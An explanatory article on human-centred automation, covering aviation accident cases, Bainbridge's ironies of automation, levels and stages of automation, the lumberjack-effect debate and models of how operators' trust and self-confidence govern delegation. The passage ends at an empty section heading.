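# Human-centred automation: how people delegate to automated systems, trust them and work with them over time

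## What human-centred automation is and where it came from

Human-centred automation is an approach to designing automated systems in which the machine works with a human operator, who stays responsible for the outcome. The operator may be a pilot, a driver, a plant controller, a doctor or a programmer. The approach belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, and took shape in aviation during the 1980s and early 1990s.

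A standard definition of human-centred automation, from NASA's Ames Research Center, is automation that works "cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives" (Billings, 1991, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*). Billings treats automation as a tool, even when it has some capacity to learn and act on its own, and leaves the person to direct both the tool and the whole system. The definition therefore excludes purely manual work and fully autonomous robots, in which nobody has a critical role after the design stage. Nearly every complex system lies between the two. Nuclear engineers later borrowed the framework. *Development of a framework of human-centered automation for the nuclear industry* warned that a "technology-centered" approach to power plants could create new kinds of human error, as it had in cockpits.

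### Accidents without a broken machine

By 1991 highly automated airliners with two pilots had been flying for ten years, and accident rates in US air transport had stayed level or fallen over that period. After airlines installed the ground proximity warning system, an automatic device that sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets too close to the terrain, crashes in which crews flew airworthy aircraft into the ground fell sharply.

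Billings found the reason in individual accident reports. On an Aeromexico DC-10 leaving Frankfurt and an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore, the automation operated as its designers had intended, but in a setting that was unsafe in those circumstances. At Detroit and Dallas, the crews of a Northwest MD-82 and a Delta 727 apparently did not check the aircraft's configuration before take-off, as airline procedures required, and the automatic warning meant to catch the omission gave no alert. Billings suspected that years of dependable service had led pilots to treat this backup as their main safeguard, and incident reports suggested that the same had happened with altitude alerts.

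Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, had already collected cases of this kind. One was the loss of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami in December 1972. The night was clear, but a landing-gear light failed to come on during the approach. The crew left the autopilot flying at 2,000 feet while they took out the bulb fitting and struggled to put it back. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. An altitude chime sounded in the cockpit, but nobody noticed, and they flew into the ground. On a Swift Aire Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles, a broken hose set off a device meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine. The device feathers the propeller of a failed engine, turning its blades edge-on to the air, but this engine had not failed. The crew then shut down the other engine, which was working, and ditched in the Pacific.

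Case histories like these cannot show how often automation causes accidents, because investigators write reports when something goes wrong, not when an autopilot or a warning saves a flight. But Billings did not need to know how often, because forecasters expected passenger numbers to grow by 75% by the end of the century. Even a constant accident rate would therefore mean more crashes, and these accidents looked preventable. The Air Transport Association, the US airlines' trade body, had complained that the industry lacked "a scientifically based philosophy of automation" to settle which tasks belong to the pilot and which to the machine, and Billings set out to supply one.

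### The operator in command

The starting point is an axiom of civil aviation. The pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, and US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to match. The human operator must therefore be in command. Billings derives six further requirements from this, each a condition for command to be more than nominal:

- The operator must be involved. A commander needs an active role, whether that means flying by hand or managing the people and machines that have the controls.
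- The operator must be informed. Without a continuing flow of information about the state and progress of the flight, Billings writes, "involvement becomes random".
- The operator must be able to monitor the automation, because it fails, and digital computers in particular tend to fail in unpredicted ways at unpredictable times.
- The automation must be predictable. Operators judge a machine against an internal model of its normal behaviour, and a fault stands out only if the normal behaviour is regular.
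- The automation must also monitor the operator, since people fail too.
- Each party must know what the others intend. A descent through 5,000 feet is an error if the pilot meant to level off at 6,000 and correct if the target was 4,000, and a monitor that lacks the target cannot tell which.

The axiom is a premise about law and accountability, so no experiment could refute it. Billings does argue for keeping a person in the aircraft at all, because weather is not fully predictable and aircraft break in ways that no designer foresaw, as when an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 failed catastrophically at Sioux City in 1989. People can pick a signal out of noise, reason under uncertainty and apply lessons from one problem to another. The six requirements are easier to test, because they are claims about what people need to command well. The requirement about monitoring looks the weakest, because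 forty years earlier a group of psychologists had studied the same job and concluded that people are bad at it.

### From the Fitts list to the ironies of automation

Those ten psychologists were planning research for American air traffic control. Paul Fitts edited their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), which included a comparison of people with the machines of the day that became known as the Fitts list.

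| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
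| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Taken literally, the Fitts list is a rule for giving each task to whichever party, person or machine, does it better. Critics have attacked that rule ever since. Some hold that automating a task changes the work that remains for the person, so nobody can swap one party for the other and leave everything else as it was. Others see a paradox in the comparison, because anyone who can describe a human function exactly enough to compare it with a machine's can probably build a machine to perform it. Fitts himself later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a theory of what designers do. They argue that routine work does go to machines first, even though computers have since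 taken over some of the human column, including inductive reasoning in the form of machine learning. That defence seems right, but describing what designers automate doesn't show what happens to the person afterwards.

The chapter that contains the list touches on that question, though de Winter and Dodou agree with an earlier critic that people cite the 1951 report far more often than they read it. Fitts and the other psychologists warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control. They doubted that a controller who had not just been following the traffic could step in during an emergency. They also noted that long periods of inactivity make people bored and inattentive, and concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people and not the reverse.

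Industry largely went the other way, and by the 1980s the operator's usual job was supervisory control, a term closely associated with Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes people who set the initial conditions, watch, make occasional adjustments, and receive information from a computer that itself closes the control loop, meaning that it senses the results of its own actions and corrects them. With a household thermostat, for example, the resident picks a temperature and the device switches the boiler on and off. In the report, experts admitted to being "neophytes" at designing such systems on an industrial scale.

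By then, Wiener and Curry had shifted the question from whether engineers could automate a cockpit function, which they almost always could, to whether they should. They suspected that cockpit automation had already passed its optimal point. They also distinguished automating control, where the pilot monitors the computer, from automating monitoring, where the computer monitors the pilot. A designer can choose how far to automate each independently. Leaving both manual risks high workload and fatigue, while automating both risks boredom, complacency and declining competence. Later researchers divided automation more finely, into stages and levels.

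*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of the problem, is about process plants. It begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to eliminate the operator. One irony is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble in operation. The larger irony is that the designer still leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and often little thought has gone into supporting the person who does them. They are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

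Automation then takes away the practice and knowledge that those remaining tasks require. Bainbridge works through the loss piece by piece:

- Manual skill fades. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one sends it swinging around the target. After a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.
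- Knowledge of the process fades as well. People retrieve what they use often, and they build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace it. Bainbridge reports a worry that early automated plants were living off the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.
- A sense of the current state takes time to build. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over in a hurry has no such half hour.

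People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" and concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

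Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument. It draws on the vigilance experiments and some studies of process operators, and it offers few measurements of how large any of these losses are. Even so, Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation*, which reuses her title, judged the issues still unresolved more than three decades later. Billings's requirement of involvement can be read as a reply to Bainbridge that operators who cannot watch passively should be given something to do. Experiments can test whether this is enough.

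### Trust, awareness, modes and misuse

Testing these ideas requires distinguishing trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act. A person can rely on a system without trusting it. For example, a driver lost in a strange city may have a low opinion of the satellite navigation but follow it because they have nothing better.

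Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver about to change lanes sees a van in the mirror, realises it is closing fast, and expects it to be alongside in two seconds. Bainbridge's operators were building this awareness when they came in early.

A mode is a machine setting that determines how the machine responds to a given input or situation. On a keyboard, the A key types a small letter or a capital depending on caps lock, and most people have typed in capitals without noticing that it was on. Cockpit systems have many more modes, and confusing them can have more serious consequences. Kathy Abbott of NASA told the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal that mode confusion was foremost among the new errors that cockpit design had made possible. In a later book, Billings traced the main problems of aviation automation to its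 complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. Hidden modes are a clear example of opacity.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into four categories. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off, as when a driver sets cruise control on an empty motorway and cancels it in traffic. Misuse is relying on automation too much, such as following the navigation onto a flooded road. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give a more serious example, in which the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground.

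Disuse is the neglect of automation that would help, as when a cook takes the battery out of a smoke alarm because burnt toast keeps setting it off. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and the false alarms to neglect of base rates. Suppose a detector catches every real fault and gives a false alarm on only 1% of sound cases. If one case in 10,000 is a real fault, there will be about 100 false alarms for every true one, and it is reasonable for an operator to stop listening.

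Designers and managers commit the last of the four, abuse, when they automate a function without regard for its effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. A supermarket does this on a small scale when it installs self-service tills and leaves one assistant to deal with whatever they reject. Bainbridge's leftover tasks are an industrial example. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse by designers can promote misuse and disuse by operators.

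Put together, these ideas yield five predictions that experiments, field studies and accident records can test:

1. Delegation follows trust. People hand over more to a system they trust more.
2. Trust can be miscalibrated, running above or below what the system can really do.
3. Reliable automation weakens monitoring. The more rarely a system fails, the less its operators check it, and the likelier they are to miss a failure when it comes.
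4. Opaque modes cause surprises. Where a machine's current mode is hard to see, operators will sometimes expect the wrong behaviour from it.
5. Unused skills decay. People who stop doing a task by hand become worse at it.

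## Dividing the work: stages, levels and the cost of automation failure

The Fitts list assigns each task entirely to a person or a machine. Most real systems divide a task between the two, and how they divide it may affect how well the operator copes when the machine fails. Testing this requires a way to describe how much of the task the machine does.

### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. In simplified form they are:

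1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
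9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Levels 5 and 6 differ greatly in what happens when the person doesn't respond. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person agrees, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. If a doctor has gone to another bed, a level 5 system leaves the patient untreated, while a level 6 system treats the patient without the doctor's approval.

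The list is about choosing an action, but an operator also has to notice that something needs doing and work out what is wrong. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided automation into four stages, each of which can run from fully manual to fully automatic. A hospital might automate all four for a patient with diabetes in intensive care:

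- **Information acquisition.** A sensor measures the patient's blood sugar every few minutes and draws the nurse's attention to abnormal readings.
- **Information analysis.** Software combines the readings with the patient's meals and drugs and concludes that blood sugar will soon be dangerously high.
- **Decision and action selection.** The software recommends a dose of insulin.
- **Action implementation.** A pump delivers the dose.

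The level of automation can be set independently at each stage. A hospital can let software make the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment to the doctor, or have the doctor make the diagnosis and let software automatically choose the treatment based on it. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge an arrangement mainly by its effect on the operator's performance, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions.

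Wickens and others later merged stages and levels into one ordering, the degree of automation. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree if it has more authority within a stage, extends to a later stage, or both. Suppose each stage scores 0 for manual, 1 for partly automated and 2 for fully automated. A monitor that measures and diagnoses but gives no advice scores (2, 2, 0, 0). Adding a suggested dose makes it (2, 2, 1, 0), and adding a pump makes it (2, 2, 1, 2). Each addition leaves the other stages unchanged, so the order of the three systems is clear.

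Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked by their overall level of automation. The monitor that diagnoses without advising, (2, 2, 0, 0), automates more of the analysis than one that only lists possible diagnoses but suggests a dose, (2, 1, 1, 0). However, the first monitor automates less of the choice of action. To rank them, a researcher would need to know how much automated diagnosis equals one step of automated treatment, and nobody knows this. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.

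### The predicted trade-off

Researchers call their main prediction about this ordering the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. As the degree of automation rises, routine performance should improve and workload should drop, but performance should suffer more when the automation fails, because the operator has lost track of the process and must quickly take it over again. This is a quantitative version of Bainbridge's irony that automation removes the practice and knowledge needed for a takeover.

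Whether a higher degree of automation is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose it gains g in each routine case, loses an extra L in each failure, and fails with probability p. The average gain per case is then (1 − p)g − pL, which is positive only when p is below g/(g + L).

Suppose an automatic fault handler in a control room saves two minutes on every fault it deals with correctly. When it fails, the operator, who is out of touch with the plant, takes 38 minutes longer than someone who had been doing the work by hand. The threshold is 2/(2 + 38), or 5%. If the handler fails on one fault in a hundred, it saves an average of 1.6 minutes per fault. If it fails on one in ten, it adds an average of two minutes per fault.

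In safety-critical work, L can be very large. If a failure does 100,000 times as much harm as a routine case does good, the automation must fail less than about once in 100,000 cases to do more good than harm, and confirming such a low failure rate takes a very long record. L can also rise as the automation becomes more reliable, because operators tend to check a reliable machine less, and each failure can then do more harm.

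The trade-off also depends on how performance after a failure changes as automation increases. Designers can automate to a high degree without worsening that performance if it stays level until then, but if it declines steadily from the start, every gain from automation makes failures harder to handle. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris suggested that intermediate levels were best, since they would keep the operator involved while still giving some of the benefit.

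### What the experiments found

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had thirty people run a simulated control task and varied how the person and the computer divided four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Automating implementation improved routine performance most, but people who no longer implemented actions themselves recovered worse when the automation failed. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

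Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested the later stages more directly. They had 56 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, which ran by itself until a valve or sensor failed. Some students found and repaired faults by hand. Others had one of three aids:

- an aid that diagnosed the fault and left the rest to the student;
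- an aid that also listed the actions to take;
- an aid that diagnosed the fault, listed the actions and carried them out once the student confirmed.

The aids improved performance and reduced workload. When the students had to work without an aid again, only those who had used the one that carried out the actions had problems. However, the tendency to accept an aid's diagnosis without enough checking did not depend on the degree of automation. Some drawbacks of automation may therefore appear as soon as an aid is useful and grow little with further automation.

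Manzey and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that disagree. Sarter and Schroeder had pilots deal with ice on the aircraft, using an aid that either only identified where the ice was or also recommended what to do. Accurate aids helped, but inaccurate ones left pilots worse off than having no aid, even more so when the aid recommended an action. Lorenz and others found the opposite pattern in a process control task. People whose aid acted on its own unless they vetoed it did better after the aid broke down completely than people whose aid only gave advice, apparently because they spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses. Differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make that result hard to interpret.

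In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Huiyang Li published a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of separate studies. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, and ranked the degrees within each experiment. Because few of the studies had reported how large their effects were, they ranked the results too, giving tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly.

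They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. It runs from +1, when every pair of conditions falls in the same order in both rankings, to −1, when every pair falls in the opposite order. In Manzey's experiment, for instance, students who had used the most automated aid did worse on returning to manual work, while the other two aids tied. Two of the three pairs run against the degree of automation and one is a tie, which gives −2/√6, or −.816. Onnasch's team averaged such values across experiments:

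| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −.242 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. The evidence is strongest for the benefit to routine work, where the p value of .0005 means that chance alone would rarely produce so large an average. The evidence is weaker for losses in return-to-manual performance and situation awareness. Their p values were .031 and .049 in one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double both values, putting them above the usual cut-off of .05. Results for situation awareness were also mixed, with five of the eleven experiments finding a loss, four finding no effect and two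 finding an improvement. Tau describes the consistency of an ordering and not the size of a drop, so a tau of −.337 doesn't mean that performance fell by a third.

Onnasch's team thought that the costs rose sharply at the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects actions. Among the six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau averaged .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. The team suggested that people remember a situation better when they have had to choose what to do about it. They also rejected the rule that medium automation is best, and advised that operators should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if taking over by hand matters.

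The advice is sensible, but exactly where the boundary lies is doubtful. Only two of the six experiments provided a figure for return-to-manual performance, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. In the 2012 experiment, problems began one step after the proposed boundary, with the aid that carried out the repair and not the one that listed what to do. Endsley and Kaber had also found that the harm came from automating implementation. Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots is better evidence for the boundary, though the pilots were responding to bad advice, not to the loss of their aid.

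### Does it hold for professionals?

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that any of this applies to a control room. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of the four used military personnel, in one case on tasks outside their expertise. Of the other two, one used air traffic controllers and the other airline pilots. The four experiments show little sign of a trade-off. But only the one with controllers measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no effect. The other three could not have detected a decline in it.

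Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes from nuclear power. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports an experiment with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which simulates a whole plant. The crews followed operating procedures with a computer system, at one manual setting and three higher degrees of automation. In one phase, they tested a pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. The crews were supposed to close a separate block valve to prevent a loss of coolant. Later disturbances made the stuck valve relevant again.

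The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation would have handled the stuck valve worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such effect, and no change in workload. Situation awareness rose substantially with the degree of automation.

In the same issue of the journal, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections:

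- What failed was a valve in the plant, and not the computer system that helped the crews with their procedures. An aid that keeps working might well help people manage a fault elsewhere.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which process parameters were important. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failure.
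- With eight crews, it may have been too small to detect a real difference.
- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, which is what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They answered the point about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had in mind. Automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the type of failure. The automated procedure did stop, so the crews lost some of its help. But an aid that stops at a stuck valve makes the problem fairly plain. The experiment tested only this kind of failure, not an aid that recommends the wrong step, which is harder to notice.

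The lack of a measure of routine performance is a harder objection to answer. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reanalysed another experiment that partly fills this gap. In a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting failure performance, situation awareness or workload. However, most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures.

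By 2024 the debate had turned to what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson drew on aviation accidents and incidents to argue that researchers define the term too narrowly or too broadly. Experimenters usually create a failure by switching the automation off. In an aircraft, a faulty sensor may feed false data to an autopilot that is working as designed. If operators respond differently to these two kinds of failure, the laboratory results could apply to sudden breakdowns but be a poor guide to accidents.

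Newer work has not settled the matter. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 and found lower workload and moderate gains in performance and safety, but for automation that changes the division of work during the task, which is a different question. There is moderate evidence of a trade-off among novices on short simulated tasks, but too little evidence to tell whether it exists for crews who know their plant.

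### Levels in practice, and control as a second dimension

Real work may not fit into levels of automation, which is a more basic difficulty for designers. In a 1998 nuclear simulator study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classifications from records of how many automatic devices had been active and for how long. They tried counting activations, adding up durations, combining the two and subtracting the operators' manual work. None of the formulas reproduced the experts' ratings, and the researchers could justify almost any classification by choosing among the formulas.

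Several airlines ran into similar trouble, according to a 2013 report by a working group of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, which Jamieson and Skraaning quote. The airlines had begun with rigid definitions of levels, but after some experience they decided that the simple hierarchy did not exist. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic control of engine thrust and the flight director (a display that shows them how to steer) independently and in many combinations. A pilot might steer by hand while the computer controls the thrust, or control the thrust by hand while the autopilot steers. As with the two glucose monitors, neither is plainly more automated than the other. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

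Other industries are divided over whether levels of automation are useful. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil and gas drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present had found them useful, and nobody said yes. Car makers use a standard with six levels, from no automation to full automation, although it leaves out systems such as automatic emergency braking. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of automation as part of a shared language for design teams. Levels can serve that purpose even if they predict performance badly, because people can agree on what a computer may do without agreeing on what will happen when it fails.

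Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to the scale itself. A single line from human control to computer automation implies that more of one must mean less of the other. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, separates them into two dimensions, which gives four combinations:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | Surgical robots that let a surgeon make finer incisions |
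| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for both high automation and high human control. Airbags, by contrast, must deploy without human approval because there is no time for it. Too much of either automation or human control is dangerous. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system could push the nose down, but the pilots' manual did not describe it and their training did not cover how to override it. To limit human control, some railways automatically stop drivers from taking curves too fast, and jet engines will not go into reverse thrust until the aircraft is on the ground.

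The ten levels and Shneiderman's account describe different kinds of control, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe who makes a particular decision. More automation then means less human control almost by definition, since a computer that sets a dose takes that decision from the doctor. Shneiderman describes control over the result, and automating small decisions can give the operator more say over large ones. A photographer who lets the camera focus, for example, gives up one decision but may get closer to the picture they wanted.

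But high control in this sense does not prevent the lumberjack effect. A surgeon may direct every movement of a robot and still have to finish the operation by hand if the robot breaks down. The result then depends on how well the surgeon can still operate without it. Shneiderman supports his argument with examples of good and bad design and does not measure how people perform after a failure.

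## How operators decide whether to hand over a task

Stages and levels describe what a machine can do, but in many jobs the operator can choose not to use it. A pilot can fly an approach by hand even when the autopilot works, and a programmer can ignore a suggested line of code. In the best-known model of this choice, operators delegate a task when their trust in the automation exceeds their confidence in doing the task by hand.

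This would explain why a lost driver follows satellite navigation they have little faith in, since they trust their own sense of direction even less. It would also explain why a skilled driver may admire a parking aid but never use it.

Lee and Moray (1992) suggested the model in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, after analysing how people responded to faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Much of what researchers know about delegation comes from experiments with this simulation and its successors.

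### The pasteurisation plant

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants pasteurised a liquid, which means heating it enough to kill germs without spoiling it. They ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed ten practice trials and fifty experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

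A later version of the plant processed orange juice. Operators adjusted the juice flow, the steam flow and the heater, trying to produce as much as they could without burning the juice or having to recycle it. The simulation included the time lags of a real plant, so adjustments took a while to show their effect, which made manual control harder. People could still learn to do the job by hand, so they had a real choice about whether to hand it over. They could also take back control of one pump and leave the rest automated.

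Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with the plant. In the first, the effects of a fault on trust spread over several trials. In the second, operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence, combined with each person's standing bias for or against automation, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much they used each of the three automatic controllers. The third experiment replicated this result with different faults, and the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators checked the automation more often when they did not trust it. Lee and Moray published the central results in 1994 under the same title as the thesis.

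### An equation for the share of automatic control

The 1994 model is a time-series equation, meaning that it predicts each trial partly from the one before. In simplified notation it is:

A(t) = φ × A(t − 1) + β × [T(t) − S(t)] + γ × B + e(t)

- A(t) is the share of trial t that the operator spends in automatic control, and A(t − 1) is the share in the previous trial.
- φ is the inertia. At 0, the previous trial makes no difference, and the closer φ is to 1, the more people carry on as before.
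- T(t) − S(t) is trust minus self-confidence, and β is the weight this difference carries.
- B is the operator's lasting preference for automatic or manual control, and γ is its weight.
- e(t) is whatever the other terms fail to explain.

As an invented example, suppose φ is 0.8, each point of difference between trust and self-confidence adds 4 percentage points, and the operator's preference for automation adds 10. With trust at 8 and self-confidence at 6, use of the automation settles at 90%, because 0.8 × 90 + 4 × 2 + 10 = 90. Then a pump fails and trust drops to 4, two points below self-confidence. The equation now gives 0.8 × 90 + 4 × (−2) + 10, or 74%, so the operator still spends most of the trial in automatic, whereas an operator who simply compared trust with self-confidence would take over at once. If trust stays at 4, the share falls to about 61% on the next trial and 51% on the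 one after.

The preference term matters too. An operator with the same ratings but no preference either way would have settled at 40% before the fault, not 90%. Two operators can therefore give the same ratings to the machine and to their own skill, yet run the plant quite differently.

### Why people stay with what they are using

A smooth decline from 90% to 74% to 61% may describe the average better than it describes any one person. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, examined data from 24 people who each ran the orange juice plant for 38 four-minute trials. Within a trial, people usually spent either all of their time in automatic or none of it.

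Gao and Lee explained how operators choose between automatic and manual control with a switching threshold. In their model, which measures trust and self-confidence on the same scale, an operator in automatic changes to manual only when self-confidence exceeds trust by more than 0.27, and changes back only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same margin. If trust is 0.5 and self-confidence is 0.6, the operator stays in the current mode, whether automatic or manual.

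The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how people divided their time across four experimental conditions. In the condition with the best fit, setting the threshold to zero cut this from 79% to 6%, while letting trust and self-confidence adjust instantly cut it only to 77%. The inertia in people's behaviour may therefore come more from a reluctance to switch than from attitudes that change slowly. However, Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit these same data, so another experiment would be a better test.

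Their model also includes a feedback loop that can perpetuate a poor choice. An operator who leaves the plant in automatic can see how well the automation performs, but learns nothing new about their own manual control. If they began with too little confidence in themselves, they never get the evidence that would correct it. With some machines, an operator who works manually also learns nothing about the automation. For example, people can't find out how well a photocopier sorts pages without letting it sort some.

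### What the model leaves out

Operators can trust a machine more than themselves and still do the job by hand. Lee and See say this can happen because the operator has no time to engage the automation, or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. They credit the point about effort to Alex Kirlik, who argued in 1993 that operators can be right to leave an aid unused. For example, if setting up an autopilot takes 40 seconds of a pilot's attention and then saves 10 seconds in every minute, using it for less than four minutes takes more attention than it saves. A pilot who trusts the autopilot completely may therefore still fly a three-minute leg by hand.

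Deciding whether and how to use an aid also takes effort, which Parasuraman and Riley call cognitive overhead in *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*. They argue that this effort can put people off an aid that would help them. They also mention two studies that found no relationship between attitudes to automation and reliance on it, which is hard to reconcile with Lee's finding that attitudes matched the biases in the plant.

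Operators often say that they hand tasks to automation when they are busy, yet making a task harder in the laboratory often fails to change what they do. In Victor Riley's experiments in the 1990s, neither the difficulty of the task nor people's accuracy when working by hand seemed to affect whether they turned the automation on. Their self-confidence did have an effect, although it was a poor guide to their skill. Riley varied many things at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

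Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the question again with larger samples. In the first of three experiments, about 150 students ran a simulated warehouse. They had to dispatch each truck as soon as it was full while also matching the codes on packages, and could choose an aid that told them when a truck was ready. Patton made the package task harder by using codes with similar-looking letters. Accuracy fell from 93% to 81% on the packages and from 63% to 57% on the trucks. But the shares of students who chose the aid in the two conditions, 60% and 55%, did not differ significantly, and their confidence in handling the trucks by hand hardly changed.

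The result changed when Patton made the automated task harder. In the third experiment, 86 people tried to work out which ship on a screen was hunting or shadowing their own, and could use an aid that highlighted suspects. They used the aid 45% of the time with two other ships on the screen, 78% with fifteen and 83% with twenty-eight. Self-confidence also fell between two ships and fifteen, but the number of ships still predicted use of the aid after Patton controlled for self-confidence. Difficulty therefore seems to affect whether people use automation, at least when the difference in difficulty is large and the harder task is the one the machine would take over.

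Risk may also change the decision. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) modelled drivers whose reliance on automation changes when trust, perceived risk and workload meet certain thresholds. They fitted the model separately to each of 16 people during a continuous drive, but this group is too small to show how much risk matters to drivers in general. Risk could also either increase or decrease reliance. On an icy road, one driver might want the car's faster reactions, while another might prefer to steer.

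Accountability is harder to study in a simulated juice plant because nobody has to answer for a spoiled batch, whereas a pilot in command or a doctor is held responsible for the result. A doctor who expects to be blamed for accepting a wrong dose from a machine might calculate every dose by hand. If the hospital has endorsed the machine, the same doctor might accept its doses because overruling it would be harder to defend. Neither decision necessarily reflects how the doctor rates the machine's accuracy or their own.

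### How people respond when the machine errs

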